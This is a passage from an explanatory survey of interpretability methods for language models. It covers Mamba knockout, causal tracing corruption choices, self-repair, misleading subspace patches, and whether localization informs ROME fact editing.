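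Mamba models are a harder test of the account because they have no attention. Instead, each feature has a running state. At every token, the model multiplies this state by a factor A and adds the feature's new input multiplied by a factor B. The feature's output is the state multiplied by a factor C, and all three factors can change from token to token. The influence of one token on a later one is therefore the product of B at the earlier token, the A values in between and C at the later token. This product acts like an attention weight, so researchers can set it to zero. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) did this for 672 facts that all its main models got right.

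One part of the account held for every model tested, including Llama 3 and Mistral. Blocking information flow from the subject to the last token in the later-middle layers clearly reduced the probability of the right answer. But GPT-2 depended on the relation in very early layers, whereas the Mamba models depended on it only in later ones. GPT-2 also relied heavily on the first token of the prompt, and the Mamba models didn't.

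The effect of blocking the subject came mostly from features that decay slowly. If A is 0.9 at every step, 59% of a signal remains after five tokens, but if A is 0.1, only 0.001% remains. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of features had nearly the same effect as blocking them all, and blocking the fastest-decaying third had almost none.

Endy and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a more intricate pattern because they blocked whole windows of layers. Knockout also gives no information about operations within a single token, and it identifies important connections but not what passes through them.

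### Attention weights, blocking and restoring compared

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, November 2026) applied several methods to Laya, a model with 421 million weights that chooses between options. Each option has a name and a description, and Laya scores it at a marker token placed in front of it. The researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions. On a sample of 320 such questions, a version of Laya that they had trained further chose the option with the right name and the wrong description 66.9% of the time.

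Blocking each marker from its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of the model's 28 cut this to 16.2%. Accuracy on questions with the original names barely changed (90.3% to 90.0%), so general damage to the model does not explain the drop. Blocking the markers from the question, the text or the other options in the same layers had little effect.

Khan and colleagues checked the result by running the questions with moved names and restoring the vectors from the original questions, either at the markers or at the names. The table gives the share of the right option's lost lead that restoring each kind of vector recovered, for the question types they had used to choose which components to study.

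| Layer | Markers restored | Names restored |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 91% |
| 12 | 4% | 93% |
| 16 | 90% | 56% |
| 20 | 97% | 17% |
| 24 | 100% | 0% |

Correcting the names repairs the decision up to layer 12. By layer 20, the markers have received the information, and correcting the names mostly no longer works. Blocking and restoring therefore place the transfer at roughly the same layers.

Across windows of four layers, blocking tended to have a larger effect where markers attended more to names (rank correlation 0.73), although there were only 13 overlapping windows. Across the 448 heads, attention to the name had no relation to the effect of ablating the head (correlation 0.01). Ablating the most important head changed the rate by only 8.8 percentage points, so no single head was essential.

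Probes could read an option's name at its marker from the first layer on, but blocking the flow from names to markers in the first eight layers made almost no difference. Probes alone would therefore have suggested the wrong layers. The researchers had also predicted that the transfer would happen early, and 9 of their 12 scored predictions failed.

They also trained a version of Laya on examples with altered names, which reduced the shortcut to 11.2%. But when they blocked the markers from the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the model again followed the names 55.9% of the time. The route from the names was still there, and the descriptions had outweighed it. The questions were all synthetic and the study covers one unusual architecture, but it clearly shows that an intervention can reveal a flow that can't be seen from the model's outputs alone.

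### The choice of corruption and score

The results of causal tracing depend on how researchers damage the input. Adding noise makes the subject unrecognisable, whereas replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" gives the model another normal prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. With noise, the effect of restoring feed-forward blocks peaked clearly around layer 16. With replaced subjects, the peak nearly disappeared, and it was two to five times lower across window sizes.

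One reason may be that the methods test different things. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so replacing one with the other preserves that shared information and tests only what distinguishes Paris from Rome, while noise removes the shared information as well.

Zhang and Nanda suspect a more serious problem, that noise puts the network into states that never occurred in training. In the Mary circuit, the name mover heads normally give the right name 58% of their attention. With noise on the second "John", they divided their attention between "Mary" (26%) and "John" (21%). When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads attended mainly to "John", which was now the right answer. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers, brought back the model's full preference for "Mary" after the replacement, but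 only about half of it after noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

The same concern applies to every ablation and knockout. In Mamba-1, blocking the last token from its own earlier state in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever that probability had been before. Endy and colleagues do not explain this. The intervention may have produced an unnatural state that happens to favour the right word, since it seems unlikely that the model normally identifies every answer with near certainty and then suppresses it.

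Restoring several layers together can also exaggerate a peak. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring three, five or ten feed-forward blocks at once gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the one they got by adding up the blocks' separate effects. The layers might work together, but such a result can't show that any one of them stores the fact.

Finally, the choice of score can affect which heads a test finds. In one experiment on the Mary task, the average probability of the right name after corruption was 3%. Restoring a head that works against the right name could lower this by at most 3 percentage points, so the test missed one of the two known heads of this kind. The test found both when it used the logit difference, which has no such floor. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the logit difference and, where possible, replacing tokens instead of adding noise.

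### Self-repair

A block can have little effect because the path was unimportant or because the rest of the network compensated for the block. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might lead to backup components.

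Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the right next token. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit. When researchers replace its output with one from an unrelated text, its direct effect falls to about zero, but the logit drops by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and a researcher who looked only at the logit would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

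Self-repair occurred in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the right answer became more likely after the ablation. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

Part of the effect, possibly about 30%, comes from the final rescaling step. This step divides the last vector by its size, and removing a head usually makes the vector smaller. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then with no other compensation

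change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. This smaller drop doesn't require a backup component, because dividing by a smaller number increases all the other contributions to the logit.

Some compensation may also be a by-product of normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between adjacent additions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Changing the strength of one layer's addition led the next layer to adjust its correction. Weakening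 a layer therefore also weakens the next layer's correction, which reduces the overall damage.

This finding complicates the idea that early layers steadily enrich the subject's vector, because some of what a layer writes may disappear one layer later. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, one of the two models on which the three-step account is based, so the process may be less orderly in newer models than in that account.

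Self-repair makes a path look less important than it is, while unnatural states can make it look more important. The size of an effect is therefore hard to interpret without controls, such as blocking other paths in the same layers.

### Patching that activates an unused path

Researchers often want to change one piece of information in an activation and leave the rest alone, so they patch only a subspace, meaning one or more directions within the activation vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output in the expected way by activating a path that the network wasn't using.

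Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for Seattle and −1 for Paris, but no later component uses it. The second could change the answer, with positive values favouring Seattle and negative values favouring Paris, but in normal runs it is always 0. So the activation is (1, 0) for Seattle and (−1, 0) for Paris, and neither vector affects the output.

A researcher now patches the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from the Paris run into the Seattle run. The activation's component along v has to change from 1/√2 to −1/√2, a difference of −√2:

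(1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The second entry is now −1, so the output moves towards Paris. The researcher might conclude that the network stores the city along v, but in normal runs this activation doesn't affect the answer. Patching the whole vector would give (−1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, which would reveal the mistake.

Makelov and colleagues argue that subspace patching needs additional evidence, though they don't reject the method. A successful patch shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses that direction.

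### Where a fact is located and where to edit it

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should also help to change the fact. Meng and colleagues designed an editing method, ROME, based on this idea. It treats a weight matrix W in a feed-forward block as a lookup table that converts a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value containing facts about it. To replace the old value Wk with a new value v, a simplified version of the method sets

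W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Then W′k = v, and any key at right angles to k still gives the same value as before. The full method also accounts for how keys are distributed in ordinary text. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test. Meng and colleagues took this success as support for their account of where facts are stored. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later applied ROME to several weight matrices in a Mamba model.

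In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J gets right to test whether edits worked better in the layers where tracing located each fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

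There was little variation in these results for tracing to explain, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation (58.5% on average), yet tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to work on the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses.

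One interpretation is that tracing gets the location wrong. Zhang and Nanda's results somewhat support this, since the peak in the middle layers depends so much on the type of corruption. Hase and colleagues prefer another interpretation, that tracing is used to find the activations that carry a fact during a run, while editing requires a place where a change in the weights can override that fact. A model builds up information over many layers, so a strong enough edit might succeed before or after the place where the original fact enters.

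The second interpretation fits the evidence better because it explains why edits work in almost any layer. It also weakens Meng and colleagues' case. If an edit would have succeeded in nearly any layer, its success can't confirm that the fact was stored in a particular one, so their case rests on the tracing evidence alone.

### Finding out what a path carried

When a block lowers the probability of "Seattle" and similar blocks elsewhere don't, the prediction depended on that path. If a block has no effect, the path may still have mattered, because the last token could have received the information in an earlier layer or through a word in between, or another component could have compensated. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may arrive in earlier layers, which is why they blocked several layers at once.

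Even a large effect doesn't show what information the path carried. The last token might receive the word "Seattle" from the subject's vector, or it might receive only the identity of the landmark, with the attention heads' weights supplying the city. Blocking the path would remove the answer in both cases.

Reading the activations on either side of the path helps narrow down what it carries. In Geva and colleagues' experiment, the answer was rarely prominent in the subject's vector but was often the top word in what attention added to the last token. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the share of predictions where the answer was the top word in that addition from 68.2% to 30.2%. These results suggest that attention usually delivers the answer itself and needs the subject's vector to do so. Neither the reading nor the block could have established this alone. The reading is still approximate,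 especially in early layers.

Researchers could further narrow down what a vector carries by replacing it instead of removing it. If they put the Colosseum's vector in place of the Space Needle's and the answer changed to "Rome", the vector must carry something specific to the landmark. They could then ask when the building opened instead of where it is. If the same vector also produced the Colosseum's opening date, it would have to carry more than the name of a city.
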